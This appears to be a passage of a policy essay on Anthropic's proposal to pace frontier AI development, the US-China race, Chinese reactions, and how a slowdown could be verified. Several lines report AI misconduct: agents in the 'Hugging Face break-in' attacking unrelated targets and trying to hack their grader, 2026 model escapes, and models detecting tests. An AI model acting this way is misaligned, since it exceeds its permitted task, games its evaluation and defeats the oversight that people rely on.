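Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combined the two ideas in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because models increasingly helped to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet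 through a network of hijacked computers.

The essay proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government support, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
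3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that this wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

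### How much time can a lead buy?

Amodei wants companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but not to stop training. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and to use that time to make them safer. He rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

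The September essay said America's lead over China would limit how far the United States could slow down. It therefore asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) and other reports, it also called for action against smuggling, distillation and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

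A simple calculation shows why the lead matters so much. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, the middle of the range of four to eight months that most estimates supported for early 2026, and Chinese companies keep up their normal pace. Then:

months until China catches up = lead ÷ (1 − American pace)

Here the American pace is a fraction of its normal speed.

| American pace | Months until China catches up | Delay to American progress by then |
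|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 6 | 6 months |
| Half speed | 12 | 6 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 24 | 6 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer, but the total delay always equals the lead, so a six-month lead cannot provide the year or two that Amodei wants. His plan needs a longer lead, slower progress in China or an agreement. Export controls are his main way of protecting the lead, and Anthropic credits them, along with American and allied innovation, for the democracies' large advantage in computing power.

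The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese companies advance partly by copying methods or distilling American models, slower American progress would slow them too, and the lead would last longer.

The forecasting group AI Futures Project thinks even two years would be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The group estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

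### Support and opposition in the United States

Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, but President Trump showed no interest in slowing down. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would cause America to lose its advantage over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to take responsibility for what they built, but also to stay ahead of China. Leavy (2026) objected on similar grounds in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

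Others accepted that the race was dangerous but distrusted the person who wanted to slow it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition could make companies careless but did not want the industry to police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei welcomed the accord's support for steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord therefore took up part of his first proposal, but not the slower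 pace that the evaluators were meant to verify.

### Four groups of Chinese critics

The American statements of June and July received some coverage in China, but Chinese officials did not reply to them. Officials did reply within days to Amodei's essay, in which he demanded export controls.

China's foreign and commerce ministries were hostile. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive AI development. The commerce ministry, in remarks reported by Stan, took the essay as more evidence that the United States wanted to dominate AI, although Amodei wrote it as a company executive and Trump opposed its main proposal.

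**State media** attacked Amodei's motives. The nationalist newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script". Global Times and China Daily both argued that American companies exaggerated the Chinese threat to justify export controls, huge spending and rules that would keep out smaller American competitors. China Daily also objected to treating AI as a contest with a single winner.

**Technology commentators** had more varied views. Much of the business press only reported what American executives had proposed. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted that "No company will actually slow down" and said that each wanted only its rivals to do so. Anthropic's training delay is a small counterexample.

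In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that went viral in September. Liu expected AI to match his programming skills within a year. He kept working on it because other companies would develop their models anyway, and said he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI cheap and open to everyone, and especially did not want Anthropic to control the best models.

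Policy experts criticised the plan in public but were more open to pacing in private. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Zhou Mi, an international trade researcher, blamed American zero-sum thinking but also said that no country could handle AI's challenges alone.

### Rejection or scepticism?

Leicht and Singer wrote on 15 September that Beijing had rejected the idea of slowing down, though they thought its position might change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Two months later, in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) looked beyond the official statements and found more scepticism than rejection. Chinese critics mainly doubted Amodei's motives and whether the plan could work. Even the official attacks focused much more on how Amodei described China than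 on pacing itself. Some influential policy specialists told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and were interested in pacing as one response.

Better terms won't help if Beijing rejects any slowdown on principle. But if it suspects a trick, the United States could offer to accept the same limits, let Chinese experts check American compliance or discuss the chip controls.

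Sheehan and Zhuang show that pacing has some support among people who advise on policy in China, but they don't show that the country's leaders agree or claim that China embraces the idea. Their evidence of interest comes from private conversations, and specialists who talk to American researchers may be unusually open to cooperation.

### Would pacing preserve the American lead?

The strongest Chinese objection, made by the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang in the Global Times, is that Amodei wants cooperation and containment at once. Amodei accepts that pacing would eventually need China's help, yet wants to deny China chips, computing power and models so that America can stay ahead. If China joined on those terms, it would agree to slow its own models while the controls continued to hold it back, and it could remain in second place permanently.

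The history of the chip controls gives China reason to be suspicious. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy moved from preventing the misuse of AI to slowing China's progress, which led to the sweeping controls of October 2022.

Amodei responds that America can risk slowing down only while it is ahead. He told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down as well. An American slowdown by itself would help China catch up, which is why Leavy calls it a gift. Chinese and American critics each describe half of the plan, which combines a slowdown that narrows the gap with controls that widen it.

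This answer may justify keeping the controls while America slows down alone, but it gives China little reason to join later. Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a legal scholar who favour a deal, argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently second. They propose threatening to throttle China's AI development to obtain a mutual slowdown. The controls would then be something to trade rather than a permanent condition. But threats can increase enmity, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, enmity made the leading team less careful.

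### What Trump and Xi agreed

AI was on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May. Two weeks before the summit, three American specialists who were not representing their government travelled to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control over AI with Chinese researchers and officials. They concluded in *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) that there was a basis for structured talks on the subject.

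When Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said the two governments would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xi said AI must develop under human control. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

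The channel could help if, for example, an agent from one country broke into a power company in the other and the victim suspected a deliberate attack. But it deals with incidents that have already happened. It does not limit training, set common tests or let either country inspect the other's laboratories. Its value also depends on each government learning about failures at home and being willing to report them.

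### Beijing's own warnings and plans

While Chinese officials criticised Amodei, Party publications described some of the same dangers he did. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

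The essay is some evidence that Beijing does not regard loss of control over AI as an American invention. But an essay in a Party journal does not bind companies, and expressing concern about the danger can also help China seek a larger role in global AI governance.

The NDRC's promise that month of safety standards for the whole life of an AI system could have more practical effect. The 2023 rules apply only when a company offers generative AI to the public. If the new standards covered every stage, they would also apply to training, testing and use inside the company. Amodei expects recursive self-improvement to begin in these stages, and most of the known escapes of 2026 happened in them. The standards' effect would depend on their tests and on whether companies had to follow them.

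A national AI law could make such duties binding, but progress towards one has been uneven. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Scholars prepared their own versions, including one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in 2023 and another from a group led by Zhang Linghan in 2024. The State Council then dropped the draft law from its 2025 plan, which referred more loosely to legislation for AI's healthy development. The NDRC's promise in November 2026 to speed up legislation suggests renewed interest.

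Earlier technology laws give a rough idea of the timetable. China's legislature usually considers a bill three times. It passed the Data Security Law about a year after first considering it in June 2020, and the Personal Information Protection Law after ten months. An AI bill that reached the legislature in early 2027 might therefore pass around the end of that year, but a dispute between ministries could delay it much longer.

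### Can neither country slow down because the other won't?

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a common American argument for why the United States can't slow down AI development. According to this argument, America must slow down before it builds AI that escapes human control, but it can't do so unless China slows down too, and China won't.

Each of the three premises has critics.

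| Premise | Who disputes it | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| America must slow down | The Trump administration | Staying ahead of China matters more, and companies can police themselves |
| America cannot slow down unless China does | Amodei, for a limited slowdown | The American lead leaves some room |
| China won't slow down | Sheehan and Zhuang | Chinese experts have doubts that better terms might answer |

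Official Chinese critics mostly question whether American companies believe the first premise. They could also reverse the argument and say that China cannot slow down because America won't. Trump's position is good evidence for this, just as the foreign ministry's statements help Americans who make the original argument.

The second premise is weakest when "slow down" means ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety measures now under discussion would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, while America has a tenfold advantage in computing power. It adds that most supporters of a complete pause want it to bind both countries. The premise is stronger for a slowdown of several years, which would use up any lead America is likely to have.

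The risk of a unilateral slowdown also depends on what the winner of the race would gain. Bessent fears that a superintelligent China could disable American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is tempted to race although both would be safer if neither did. But he doubts that superintelligence would bring such a decisive advantage, and says that nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept. If he is right, America could fall a few months behind without disaster, and slowing down alone would be less risky.

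### Checking a slowdown

An agreement would first need to define what a slower pace means. Leicht mentions limits on models' capabilities, on computing power, or on the share of a company's resources that goes into developing new models rather than running existing ones. Capability limits require reliable tests, but models are increasingly able to detect tests. Limits on computing power become less effective as training methods improve. A company could evade a limit on development resources by describing research as ordinary use.

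Inspectors would then need to see what happened inside the companies. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have access to models, records and internal communications. That may be acceptable when an American company chooses an American evaluator, but it would be much harder to let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic or American ones into DeepSeek, because the same access could reveal trade secrets and security weaknesses. Inspectors would also have to count chips outside both countries, since Chinese companies train many of their frontier models through partners abroad.

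Singer says the science of verification is still young and nobody yet knows what is technically possible. In their letter, the employees asked for work on verification tools. The two countries could develop these tools together without first agreeing to slow down or settling the dispute over chips.
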